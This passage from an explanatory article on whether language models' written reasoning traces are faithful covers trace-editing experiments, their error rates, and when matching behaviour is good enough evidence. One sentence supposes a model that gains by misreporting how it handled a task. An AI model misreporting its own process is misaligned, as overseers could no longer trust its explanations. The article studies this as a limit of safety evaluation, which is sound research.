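Changing the item tests what an explanation implies about other questions, but a researcher can also edit the reasoning trace to test whether it affects the answer to the same question. Suppose a model adding 36 and 59 has written "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1". The researcher can change this to "carry 2", delete everything after it and let the model continue. An answer of 105 would show that the written carry influenced the result. An answer of 95 would mean that the model either ignored the carry or noticed the mistake. This test can't be used on a post-hoc explanation, because the model writes it after giving the answer.

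Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran such tests on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, all small by current standards. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, altered one step of the trace, cut off the rest and made the model continue. Some edits changed a number or an operation, and others inserted a false statement, such as a confident claim that a wrong option was correct. The table gives the share of continuations in which the model followed the false step to a wrong answer:

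| Model | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Exam questions (MMLU) | Hard reasoning (BBH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Gemma and Llama followed false steps more often on the sets where they were less accurate to begin with. The DeepSeek model, which was trained in extended reasoning, followed them much less often on most sets and did not show the same steady pattern.

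The school mathematics problems mostly received edited numbers, while the other two sets received false statements, so the table doesn't separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of the kind of edit. To separate them, Jia and Mu also edited numbers in a hard set of multistep arithmetic problems. Gemma followed the error 64.5% of the time on these problems, compared with 3.9% on school mathematics, so difficulty matters. The kind of edit matters too, since Gemma followed false statements in the same arithmetic problems only 18.6% of the time.

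The rates on hard reasoning may be too high. Two people checked a random sample and counted 24% of those continuations as following the error, whereas the automatic labels gave 44%. They counted 15% for exam questions and 0% for school mathematics, so the three kinds of task stayed in the same order. It is harder to know what happened when the answer stayed correct, because the share of these recoveries labeled as silently ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on the instructions given to the language model that did the labeling.

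A model that ignores an edited step may still have written a faithful trace. It may solve easy problems internally and accurately describe its method in text it doesn't need to reach the answer. Jia and Mu accept this and say their test measures whether the trace constrains the answer, not whether it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Mayne and colleagues expect these two properties to diverge further as more capable models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. They therefore want explanations to be accurate whether or not they influence the answer.

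Evidence from a model following a false step is equally limited. It shows that the model can use the written number, but the number may have come from a process that the trace doesn't describe. If a model writes "6 + 9 = 15" and then uses the 15, the trace accurately records an intermediate result but doesn't show how the network got 15 from 6 and 9.

Dalton's study of Olmo shows that the carries a model writes down can affect its later predictions. He compared three stages of the model's *post-training*, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. After the final stage, which rewards correct answers, the model was 6.2 points more accurate with a trace than without one. Its traces also helped the versions from earlier stages more than their own traces did. Hiding statements about carries from the final model's attention changed its later predictions more than hiding random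 passages did.

The statement "I carried the one" can therefore be false when a model answers 95 at once and largely true when the same model writes the carry down and uses it. A researcher testing the statement has to specify which of these situations it describes and test the model in that situation.

### What matching behavior is good enough for

For someone who only wants to forecast a model's answers, it doesn't matter whether the model actually uses the strategy it states. Suppose a company uses a model to add invoices, and the stated method predicts the model's totals on a random sample of them. The method will probably also predict the totals for similar invoices next month. Likewise, a doctor can use a model's explanations to predict whether its assessment would change if a patient were ten years younger, as long as the explanations have predicted such changes before and the new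 patients resemble those in the test.

A model can score well on average and still fail seriously in some cases. Mayne and colleagues warn that their measure may not give enough assurance in safety-critical settings, where the worst case matters. They also leave open whether explanations that are accurate in ordinary tasks remain accurate when a model has a reason to mislead. For example, a record of correct predictions about how a model handles invoices is little help in judging it if it would gain by misreporting how it handled them.

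Matching behavior alone does not show that a model uses the matching internal process. To claim in a benchmark report that a model "adds by carrying", researchers need evidence that the carry exists inside the model and that changing it changes the answer as expected if the model carries. Behavioral evidence is enough for the narrower claim that the model's answers fit those of someone who carries.

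Behavior on unfamiliar inputs is harder to predict, because two methods that agree on every familiar item may give different answers on new ones. A model that looks only one column ahead for a carry might do well on two-number sums but fail when adding eight numbers. If it really carried in every column, the extra numbers would cause less trouble. A researcher who knew the mechanism could anticipate the failure before running the new items, but one who knew only the model's past behavior might not.

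*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* argues that there is reason to expect the addition module in Llama 3.1 8B to handle sums in forms that nobody has tested, because the model uses the same decimal machinery for plain numbers, months, weekdays and times of day. The paper adds the condition that the model must keep using the module and that the module must control the answer. A problem in an unfamiliar format might not activate the module, so a researcher would still have to test some of the new items.
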